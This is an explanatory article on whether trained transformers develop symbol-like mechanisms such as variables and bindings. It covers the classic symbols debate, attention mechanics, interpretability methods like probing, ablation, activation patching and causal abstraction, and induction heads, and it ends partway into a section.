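# Emergent symbol-like mechanisms inside trained transformers

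## Symbols, variables and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is a type of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and that most current language models use. Like other neural networks, it represents everything it processes as lists of numbers, and it gains its abilities through training, which adjusts its internal settings using large amounts of data. Its designers give it no grammar rules, logical formulas or named memory slots. Transformers can still write working computer code, do arithmetic and produce grammatical sentences, all of which researchers had long described in terms of symbols and rules. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of trained networks, have found components in transformers that behave somewhat like parts of a symbol system. Some copy a word from one place to another, regardless of which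 word it is. Others track which name goes with which property, or a word's place in a pattern. Researchers call such components emergent because they arose during training without anyone designing them.

Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether intelligence requires operations on symbols or whether networks of simple units can do without them. The findings bear on this dispute, and a single rule can introduce most of its vocabulary.

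### A rule that doubles any word

In Indonesian the plural of *buku* ("book") is *buku-buku*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the book *The Algebraic Mind*, uses this kind of doubling as one example of a pattern that people extend freely to new words. Leaving aside the exceptions that any real language has, the rule is:

plural(x) = x-x

Here x is a variable, a placeholder that stands for no particular word. When a speaker applies the rule to *buku*, that word becomes the value of x. The temporary link between them is called a binding, and the speaker can later bind x to another word. To produce the plural, the speaker has to look up the current value of x, which programmers call dereferencing. The doubling rule requires this twice.

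*Buku* serves here as a symbol: a discrete, reusable item that can appear in different structures, and that a process handles according to its place in them, regardless of its meaning. Some definitions are looser. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) applies the word "symbol" to any code that another system uses, such as the pattern of bits that stands for a letter, and observes that by this definition all current systems have symbols, including neural networks. The disagreement is over what a system can do with them.

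The output *buku-buku* is a structured representation because it has parts and the parts have positions. A position in a structure is a role, and the item that occupies it is a filler. The doubled word has two roles, first half and second half, with the same filler in both. Swapping the fillers would therefore make no difference, whereas in a sentence it usually changes the meaning. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "cats chase dogs", where the fillers *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* occupy the roles of subject, verb and object. If a network encoded this sentence by adding together one vector (a list of numbers) for each word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same code, because addition ignores order. Adding vectors for "subject" and "object" would not help, since the total would still be the same whichever noun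 was the subject. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and a network that handles sentences properly must have solved it somehow. Fillers can also be structures themselves, as when "the man who climbed up a hill" is the subject of a longer sentence, and linguists draw this nesting as a tree.

Doubling a noun to form its plural is a rule rather than a memorised list because it works equally well on nouns the speaker has never met. Marcus favours examples like this because every new input calls for a new output, which rules out memorisation. A function that sorts numbers into odd and even is much less informative, since it has only two possible outputs and several mechanisms could produce them. On Marcus's account, a system that uses variables needs some way to tell variables from values, represent relations between variables, bind a value to a variable, apply an operation to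 any value, and extract such relations from examples.

### Why ordinary networks seemed to lack symbols

The networks of the 1980s and 1990s consisted of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit summed the activity reaching it and passed on a result. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such systems have the wrong sort of parts. They reserved the word "Classical" for systems with two features. The representations in these systems have a combinatorial structure, in which complex expressions contain simpler ones and take their meaning from them. The processes respond to that structure, so that an operation applies to an expression because of its form.

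Their illustration is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A network might have a node labelled "A and B" that excites another labelled "A". This network draws the inference, but the first node only causes the second to activate and does not contain it. The network would run the same way with different labels. The Classical counterpart writes expressions on a tape and has one instruction, to write P whenever something of the form "P and Q" appears. Here the expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the instruction works for any P and Q, however long.

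Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered an obvious fix, using units for whole role–filler combinations such as "John-as-subject". But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then activate the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer-grained units could distinguish the two sentences, but a network would need roughly as many units as the language has sentences. This objection contributes to a larger argument about why anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. They accepted that someone could build a symbol system out of network units, but the network would then implement a Classical system rather than offer an alternative to it.

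Marcus's complaint is narrower and has more to do with learning. It concerns the multilayer perceptron, the standard network of the period, when trained by back-propagation. In a multilayer perceptron, activity passes forward through successive layers of units, and back-propagation adjusts each connection to reduce the error in the output. Marcus grants that a perceptron can represent a rule. For example, if each of four binary input digits is connected only to the matching output digit, the network has essentially the wiring of a copying circuit on a computer chip. A network that codes a whole number as the activity of a single unit almost inevitably has a rule, since a connection of weight 1 copies any number and one of weight 2 doubles it.

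Problems arise when several units together encode one variable. Back-propagation adjusts each output unit's connections independently of the other output units' errors, and it doesn't change the connections from an input unit that stays at zero throughout training. A perceptron trained to copy only binary numbers ending in 0 therefore typically outputs 1110 when given 1111. Nothing in the training procedure makes it treat the four digits alike. Its output fits the training data, in which the last digit was always 0, but it is not what a person would infer.

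*Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of the same book (Marcus, 2003), treats whether networks can manipulate symbols as an empirical question to settle model by model. It also breaks symbol-manipulation into separate claims: that the mind represents relations between variables, that it has recursively structured representations, and that it distinguishes individuals from kinds (Felix from cats in general). A system could satisfy one of these and fail the others. This separation is useful for studying transformers because researchers tend to find their mechanisms one at a time.

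Three positions on how networks relate to symbols have acquired names:

- Implementationalism is the view that a network which matches symbolic abilities does so by realising a classical symbol system.
- Eliminativism is the view that theories stated in terms of networks can replace symbolic theories, which are at best rough descriptions. (Fodor and Pylyshyn use "Eliminativist" for something else, the view that psychology can dispense with mental representations.)
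- Limitivism, which McCoy and colleagues credit to a 1988 paper by Paul Smolensky, is the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, such as unlimited training or unlimited size, and realise them only approximately in practice.

### How a transformer computes

Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper and *The Algebraic Mind* predate transformers, whose design differs from the perceptron's in ways that matter to both arguments.

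Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an embedding, which the model learns during training and looks up in a table. A passage of a hundred tokens becomes a hundred vectors, each with hundreds or thousands of entries. The model also needs information about each token's position, because its other components provide little information about word order.

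From there on the model keeps one running vector at each position, known as the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the usual reference for this way of looking at the architecture. In the notation of a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, one layer does the following to the stream h:

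h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each step is an addition, so the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP components have added so far. (The equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates this only slightly.) This is a large part of why transformers are well suited to being studied one component at a time. A researcher can compute what a component contributed, subtract it, and see what changes.

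The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are small networks of the type Marcus criticised. Each computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ and the offset b₁ turn the stream vector h into a much longer one. The function σ then acts on each entry separately (in the original transformer it replaced negative numbers with zero), and W₂ and b₂ return the result to the original length. The calculation is the same at every position and passes no information between positions. According to Barez and colleagues, these layers often transform features of the input or retrieve stored facts.

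Moving information between positions is the job of attention. Each attention layer contains a number of heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own learned matrices. A head multiplies the stream vector at every position by three of them, which yields three shorter vectors of length d: a query, a key and a value. Write the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, one row per position, and the keys and values likewise as K and V. The head then computes:

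softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions. The score is the dot product of the query at one position and the key at the other, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. It is high when the vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total for that query, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Language models also block each position from attending to later ones, because those include the token the model has to predict. Multiplying by V gives each position a weighted average of the values at the positions it can attend to. A fourth matrix converts that average to a vector the length of the residual stream, and the head adds this vector to the stream.

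The doubling rule shows what the three vectors are for. Suppose a model has to complete "buku-", where for simplicity the word and the hyphen are one token each. In one head, the query at the hyphen matches the key of the token directly before it, and the values encode which token it is. Suppose the scores after scaling are 4 for *buku* and 0 for the hyphen. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the vector that the head adds to the stream at the hyphen is almost entirely the value for *buku*. At the end of the model, a last calculation converts the stream at that position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and *buku* gets the highest score. If a different word comes before the hyphen and the keys encode only position, the query, keys and weights stay the same. Only the value changes, so the head adds the new word's value to the stream instead.

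Queries and keys determine which positions the model reads from, and values determine what it reads there. Different matrices produce them, so the location and the content can vary independently. This resembles indirection in programming, where a program stores an item's address and retrieves whatever is at that address. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, compare attention with the memory addressing on which symbolic computing depends, since what the model stores at one position in a text can determine which other position it reads from. In the example above, the match between query and key acts as the variable x, and the word before the hyphen is its value.

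The likeness is limited because nothing in the equation requires the keys to leave out the token's identity. Training could just as well produce keys that respond to *buku* and a few hundred other common nouns. The head would then appear to follow a doubling rule on ordinary text but fail on anything unusual. The softmax is also much less precise than an address, because it never gives any available token a weight of exactly zero, so a head always fetches a blend. If the passage had 999 other tokens scoring 0, instead of just the one hyphen, the head in the example would put only about 5 per cent of its weight on *buku*. A trained model may well learn larger scores that compensate for this, but the fetching remains approximate.

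The transformer improves on Marcus's perceptron in one respect. It applies the same matrices at every position, so training at one position also changes how the model treats the others. But each token has its own embedding, which depends on that token's appearances in the training data, so a token that never appeared is in much the same situation as the digit that was always 0.

A full model is little more than a stack of many such layers. Current models use variants of these parts, but the variants add nothing symbolic. The architecture contains no variables or trees, no slot reserved for the subject of a sentence, and no instruction for binding a value to a name. Its matrices hold random numbers before training, so anything like a variable has to develop during training.

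### What would count as finding one

Good performance cannot settle whether a trained network has acquired symbols, variables or structured representations. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a model's inputs and outputs reveal too little about the mechanism between them, and that a model may pass a test by memorising patterns that happen to correlate with the right answers. The evidence has to come from inside the network, and the definitions above suggest four signs to look for.

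One requirement for implementing a variable is that a component does the same thing whatever the variable holds, including rare words, invented words and random strings. A head that copies common nouns but often fails on nonsense syllables has learned something closer to a lookup table than a variable.

A symbol-like representation must also have a causal role in the network's behaviour. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that reads some property off the network's internal vectors, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. An observer with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. Fodor and Pylyshyn set the same condition for Classical systems, in which the structure of the symbols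 must cause the behaviour. Researchers can test for causal use by intervening, for instance by changing what looks like a binding inside the network and observing whether the output changes to match.

The third mark is recombination into new structures. Someone who has never heard the phrase "purple walrus" (an example from McCoy and colleagues) can understand it from the two words and the way they combine. A network with real roles and fillers should likewise be able to represent a word as the object of a sentence even if it has previously processed that word only as a subject. If it cannot, it may only be storing fixed word-role pairs, like the "John-as-subject" units that Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed. A network could pass the test of content but fail this one if it can copy any word it receives but cannot use that word anywhere else.

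The last mark is exactness, and it is the hardest to interpret. A correctly written program binds and fetches without error. When McCoy and colleagues edited what they took to be role–filler structure inside GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, its behaviour changed as predicted with an average accuracy of 0.903. That is high enough to show that the structure affects the output, but clearly lower than the 1.0 they would expect of a true symbol system. The shortfall could come from noise, a slightly wrong guess about the roles, or some other process that is not symbolic. Griffiths and colleagues note that human reasoners also depart from symbolic ideals because they rely on heuristics, so an inexact network could be a better model of human thought while still failing to be a classical symbol system.

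## How a mechanism inside a model is identified and tested

Researchers can record a network's internal vectors while it runs, or change those vectors and see whether the output changes. Recording takes less work and usually comes first, but only changing the vectors can show that the network depends on what the researchers found.

### Recording what a network does

Attention is the easiest thing to record. A researcher runs a text through the model and reads off the weights that a chosen head gives to each earlier position. If a head at the hyphen in "buku-" puts nearly all its weight on the word before it, and does the same for other words, it may be the head that copies the word. But the weights don't show the value vectors or what later layers do with the head's output. Barez and colleagues recount a 2019 dispute over whether attention is enough to explain what happens inside a model.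 Attention weights are mostly useful for suggesting hypotheses.

To build a probe, a researcher collects vectors from one layer, labels each with a property (say, whether the word is a subject or an object) and trains a small classifier to predict the label. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on vectors it was not trained on. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of linguistic information in networks, and the structural probe later extended this work to whole parse trees.

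The probe may have learned the property itself, which is a separate problem from whether the network uses the information. A word can usually be identified from its vector, so a large enough probe can memorise which words are nouns. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising them. With invented figures, a probe that scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels is weaker evidence than one that scores 95 and 70. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that the field never settled how complex a probe should be.

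Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares a network's internal vectors without training a classifier. The researcher records a vector for each of many inputs, computes how similar every pair is, and correlates the resulting table with one that a hypothesis predicts. If a network encodes grammatical roles, its vector for "cats" in "cats chase dogs" should resemble its vector for "dogs" in "dogs chase cats", since both are subjects. But both words also come first in their sentences, so the similarity could reflect position. When properties occur together in the chosen inputs, a high correlation doesn't show which of them the network encodes, and it never shows whether the network uses that information.

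### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much performance drops. If a model can no longer double words without a certain head, it needed that head on those inputs. The drop doesn't show what the head contributed, since a head that merely located the hyphen would be needed too. Zeros can also do general damage if they are unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Ablation may also miss a head that the model normally relies on, because other components can compensate for its loss. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions backup components that only become active when another component fails.

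Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on a different input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation substituted for the new one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component matters for recalling where the landmark is.

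To measure partial effects, researchers compare logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token. Here the old answer is "Rome" and the new one is "Paris":

s = (patched logit of Paris − patched logit of Rome) − (the same difference before patching)

With invented logits for two components, the results might be:

| Run on "The Colosseum is in" | Paris | Rome | Paris − Rome | s |
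|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4 | 9 | −5 | – |
| Component 1 patched | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 − (−5) = 7 |
| Component 2 patched | 4 | 5 | −1 | −1 − (−5) = 4 |

Patching component 1 changes the answer to "Paris". Component 2 also scores fairly high, but patching it leaves the logit for "Paris" unchanged. The patch only lowers the logit for "Rome", which almost any damage to the model's memory of the Colosseum could do. Both logits are therefore worth reporting along with s.

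These two prompts differ in landmark, city and country, so even a high score doesn't show which of them the component carries. Better pairs differ in only one respect. The patching experiments on Llama 3 use such pairs to separate a word's abstract role from the word itself. A patch can also be too large to be informative. Replacing the entire residual stream at the last position, just before the model computes its answer, will always transfer the answer.

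### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm and checks whether the network's internal states behave like the algorithm's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory, and one of its stated aims is to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to how a model actually works.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes a convenient example, two-digit addition, from an existing benchmark. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and keeps a variable for whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1, and for 18 + 11 it is 0. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 changes the algorithm's answer from 91 to 81. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network, by patching whatever is thought to hold the carry, and checks whether the network also outputs 81. Interchange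 intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of problems, in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The method also needs an alignment map, which specifies what in the network corresponds to each variable. Networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often look for a direction in the vector space rather than individual neurons. Distributed alignment search trains a rotation of the space until patches along some of the new axes have the predicted effects.

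In the hierarchical equality task, the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. Some psychologists held that this requires a symbolic architecture, and Marcus, among others, doubted that neural networks would generalise correctly on such tasks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reviews experiments in which a network trained by ordinary back-propagation did generalise. The algorithm proposed to explain this compares the objects within each pair, stores the two results, and compares those. No sets of neurons matched the two stored results, but rotating a hidden layer revealed directions that did. This is good evidence for intermediate variables in a small network built for one task, but it doesn't show that language models have them.

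### Patches that create a pathway

A patch along a single direction replaces the part of a component's target activation that lies along that direction with the same part of its source activation, and leaves the rest unchanged. Let v be a vector of length one in that direction, and let a and b be the component's activations on the source and target inputs. The patched activation is b + (p − q)v, where p and q are the dot products of a and b with v.

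Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed by activating a dormant pathway. Their toy network copies a number x through three hidden units. Unit 1 receives x, but its outgoing weight is 0. Unit 2 has an outgoing weight of 2 but always receives 0. Unit 3 receives x and passes it on with weight 1, so it does all the copying. On an input of 1 the hidden units hold (1, 0, 1), and on an input of 5 they hold (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first, along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, adds 2 to each of those units. The units then hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is the correct output for an input of 5, although the two patched units normally contribute nothing to the output.

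Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on a task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a coat to", where the answer is "Anna". A direction in one MLP layer appeared to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching this direction shrank the gap between the two names' logits by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the whole layer widened it by 8 per cent. But a second direction, in another part of the model, also has a larger effect than a patch of its whole site, and Makelov and colleagues had validated that direction as genuine. A larger effect from a direction than from its whole site is therefore a useful warning sign of an illusion, but can't identify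 one by itself.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". The test for an illusion is whether the patch still works after removing the part of v that later weights ignore. They applied this test to unit 3 of the toy network, the unit that everyone agrees does the copying. The full patch changes the output from 1 to 5, but the reduced patch only gets it to 1.8, so the test wrongly classes the only correct answer as an illusion. They also argue that the GPT-2 patches in MLP layers failed to find any structure, since their interchange intervention accuracy was at most 4.2 per cent on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6 per cent of the time.

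The reply shows that the test is too strict and that the GPT-2 example is weaker than it first appears, but it does not refute the toy example. Someone who wants to control a model may not care which pathway a patch uses. The pathway does matter to the dispute over symbols, which is about how networks compute when nobody is interfering.

More recently, Sutter and colleagues showed that a patching test can succeed even for a mechanism the model doesn't use. They tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" would take "is" and "the woman" would take "are". No competent English model works this way, but they found a map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, under which patching gender strongly shifted the verb in Pythia-1b, a small open language model. The map linked a direction that distinguishes men from women to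 an unrelated direction that affects verbs.

They used the same kind of map to find what looked like the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations alone had failed. But erasing the two dimensions involved only reduced accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Erasing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Addition therefore barely depended on the two dimensions they had found, unless other components compensated for the loss. The model may still represent the carry in some other way.

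### Too many explanations

Completely unrestricted maps can mislead even more than slightly flexible ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that with arbitrary non-linear maps, essentially any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves it. The main conditions are that the network has room for the algorithm's variables, that its layers preserve all information about the input, and that every output remains reachable from every layer. This is possible because, when the vectors still distinguish all the inputs, a powerful enough map can compute the variable itself and insert a vector that gives the desired output.

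The experiments went further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. On indirect object identification, non-linear maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy even with untrained Pythia models, whose weights were random. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. The non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data.

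Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and argue that the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives full control over the network's behaviour. They add that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and that a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. This answer is reasonable, and the failure on new names supports it. But on this account, implementationalism would be trivially true if it required only implementation in the minimal sense. The answer also gives no general rule for which maps to allow, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks.

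Too many explanations can fit a network even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, a subset of its units and connections that links input to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and on average about 536 consistent ways to interpret each one as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments between the algorithms and the network.

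XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise, so many rival explanations can fit. Marcus made a similar complaint about sorting numbers into odd and even. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline levelled off after four functions. Larger networks had more explanations. Nobody has shown how far these results apply to language models, where listing every circuit is impossible.

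Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network should have one true decomposition. Biologists study cells and organs without asking which level is the real one, and the best level depends on the purpose. This argument addresses explanations at different levels, but many of the competing explanations of the XOR network are at the same level and contradict each other about which gates it computes.

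### What makes a case convincing

Evidence for a mechanism is stronger when the researcher states the hypothesis before searching the model. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would flag about 51 of them even if none did anything relevant. Behaviour is a good source of hypotheses, and Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown because different algorithms fail in different ways. Mistakes can also support a claim about what a representation encodes. Geiger and colleagues require that a representation can be wrong. If a vector supposedly encodes the subject of a sentence, then on some of the sentences that the model misreads, the vector should encode the wrong noun and the output should be consistent with that noun.

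Ablations are more convincing in pairs. Suppose removing one group of heads stops a model from doubling invented words but leaves its knowledge of capital cities intact. Doubling may simply be the harder task, so that any damage affects it first. If removing a second group has the reverse effect, that explanation no longer works. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to separate mental functions in patients with brain injuries.

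Controls show how easily a method succeeds when there is nothing to find. They include random directions, untrained networks, random labels for probes, and absurd hypotheses for causal abstraction, such as the one about gender and verbs.

The last requirement is to test the mechanism on new inputs that differ from those used to find it in ways the proposed algorithm ignores. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found inside a model helped predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, if a model judges whether a price lies between two limits, the same variable should still work when the price is in Turkish lira.

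## Induction heads: copying a token whatever it is

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60 per cent of the tokens in a popular training corpus have already appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. Copying can therefore greatly improve a model's next-token predictions, and the best-known components that copy are induction heads. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head raises the logit of the token that followed it last time. For example, once a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers, where they could trace the mechanism in the weights.

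### Two heads in two layers

In the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for a token, the next token is B if the pattern continues. A transformer can predict this with two heads in different layers.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The stream at B then contains both B and a record that A came before it. In the later layer, the induction head's query at the final A encodes the current token, and its keys encode these records. The query therefore matches the key at B, one place after the earlier A, and the head copies B.

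Suppose a match gives a score of 5 and everything else scores 0:

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight on B is e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98. The head's output is therefore almost entirely the value vector at B, which raises the logit for B. If the model outputs B, the sequence becomes A B C A B. The new query matches the record at C, and the head predicts C. An induction head can repeat a whole passage this way, one token at a time.

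Elhage and colleagues call the part of a head that selects positions its query–key circuit, and the part that turns the selected token into a change in the prediction its output–value circuit. Let M be the product of the head's query and key matrices. Leaving aside the division by √d, the score at position i for position j is

score = xᵢᵀMxⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the stream vectors at the two positions. By the second layer, xⱼ includes whatever the first layer added. Write eⱼ for the embedding of the token at position j, and P for the product of the previous-token head's value and output matrices. If that head attends only to the position before, then

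xⱼ = eⱼ + Peⱼ₋₁

and the score contains the term eᵢᵀ(MP)eⱼ₋₁. This term compares the current token with the token before position j. The head behaves as described if MP gives a high result for two identical tokens and a low one otherwise. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement key composition, because the output of one head becomes part of another head's keys.

They checked trained heads for this form by computing eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The full output–value circuit converts each token in the vocabulary into a change in every token's logit. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, so a copying head should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative as positive. The matching term should show the same pattern.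 In the two-layer model they analysed, every induction head was strongly positive on both measures. They don't treat this as proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy.

Some models seem to use another method. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) mentions evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, rather than its identity, to the current position. The induction head then adds one to the copied position and attends there. This is closer to how a program uses an address, but it only works in models that add position information to the residual stream.

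### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the attention score xᵢᵀMxⱼ can depend only on the tokens at positions i and j and on those positions. In the sequence A B C A, the vector at position 2 contains no information about the A before it, so attention from the final A cannot select B based on the token that preceded it.

One-layer models copy more crudely. Their heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, according to statistics learned in training. Elhage and colleagues describe this behavior as a table of "skip-trigrams", each made up of an earlier token, the current token and a predicted next token. The table has systematic errors because a head computes where to attend separately from what to output. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

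Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They made each key a blend of the key at its own position and the key one position earlier:

kⱼ′ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. The change supplies information that would otherwise require an extra layer. One-layer models with the change became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an improvement that ordinary one-layer models never showed.

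Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, read the circuit directly from the weights of a two-layer model with one head per layer. The model saw a list of labelled items and had to give the label of one of them. In the first layer, each position attended to the one before it, which left a record of each item at its label's position. In the second, the query attended to the label whose record matched it. They also studied a simplified version whose training they could describe with 19 numbers. Only three of these mattered by the end: one for attaching each item to its label, one for matching the query with that record, and one for outputting the label. When they held the other 16 at zero, the circuit still formed, slightly faster. This evidence is unusually complete, but it comes from a model that had nothing else to learn.

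### The prefix-matching score

The weights of large models are much harder to read, so researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties it shows on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

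To compute a prefix-matching score, a researcher draws L random tokens, repeats the sequence once, and records each head's attention. If a(t, s) is the attention from position t to position s, then

score = average of a(t, t − L + 1) over t = L + 1, …, 2L

With L = 50, position 60 holds the same token as position 10, so the score counts the attention from position 60 to position 11. A perfect induction head would score 1. Godey and Artzi count any head above 0.3 as an induction head. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) repeat 50 random tokens four times, average over five draws, and take the heads with the highest scores.

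In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) found that the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

A high score shows that a head follows the rule on random tokens, but the head may do other things on ordinary text. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested for this in a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution to prediction remained. The previous-token head kept 99 per cent of its contribution. The induction head kept about 65 per cent when it attended only to exact matches, and also allowing matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10 percentage points. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore came from attention that the simple algorithm doesn't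 describe, even in a two-layer model.

### Copying as an operation on a variable

The repeated sequences in this test are almost certainly absent from the training data, so knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. A model can succeed only by applying the same operation to whatever tokens it receives. In the terms of the doubling rule, the current token names a variable, its earlier appearance before B binds that variable to the value B, and the induction head dereferences the variable. The binding is temporary, because the same token can have a different value in another text.

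The circuit can do this because the head's attention to B depends on what came before B, and the identity of B, which determines the output, has almost no influence on it. Olsson and colleagues observe that this largely decouples A from B, although some heads specialise in certain kinds of token. In the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, the decoupling is exact because the matching step is one number times the identity matrix, which treats every item alike. But their proof assumes training data in which no item differs systematically from the others. Natural language does not meet this assumption, so there is less reason to expect a language model to treat all tokens exactly alike.

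The usual tests are also easier than "random tokens" suggests. The tokens appear in a new order, but they come from the model's vocabulary, and researchers often leave out the rarest ones. Doan and colleagues drop the most frequent and least frequent 4 per cent. This makes sense for locating heads, but it excludes the cases where copying is most likely to depend on content.

Godey and Artzi give a reason to take those cases seriously. They trained small transformers on sequences of one repeated symbol, about the simplest copying task possible. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, an ordinary transformer reached only 34 per cent accuracy. They trace the failure to the model's last step, which converts a vector of 576 entries into a logit for every symbol. The training signal loses most of its strength as it passes back through this narrow step. Even if a head fetches every token equally well,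 the model still has to learn to turn what it fetched into an output.

Even a perfect induction head would lack two things that symbol systems have: roles separate from the tokens that fill them, and a reliable form of binding. Given "ta na ta, bo ki", a person who notices the pattern will continue with "bo", but an induction head has nothing to match because "ki" has not occurred before. Continuing the pattern requires a representation of "same as the first item", which the symbolic induction heads in Llama 3 may provide. Induction heads also bind tokens by adjacency, which can lead to wrong predictions. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" precedes "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. Olsson and colleagues found that around the time induction heads formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" there because it now expected another "Dursley".

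The circuit doesn't compose expressions either. An induction head copies one token, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's instruction for "P and Q" can return an expression that itself has parts. Later layers can read the copied token, but nothing in the circuit marks it as part of a larger expression.

### Approximate matches and whole words

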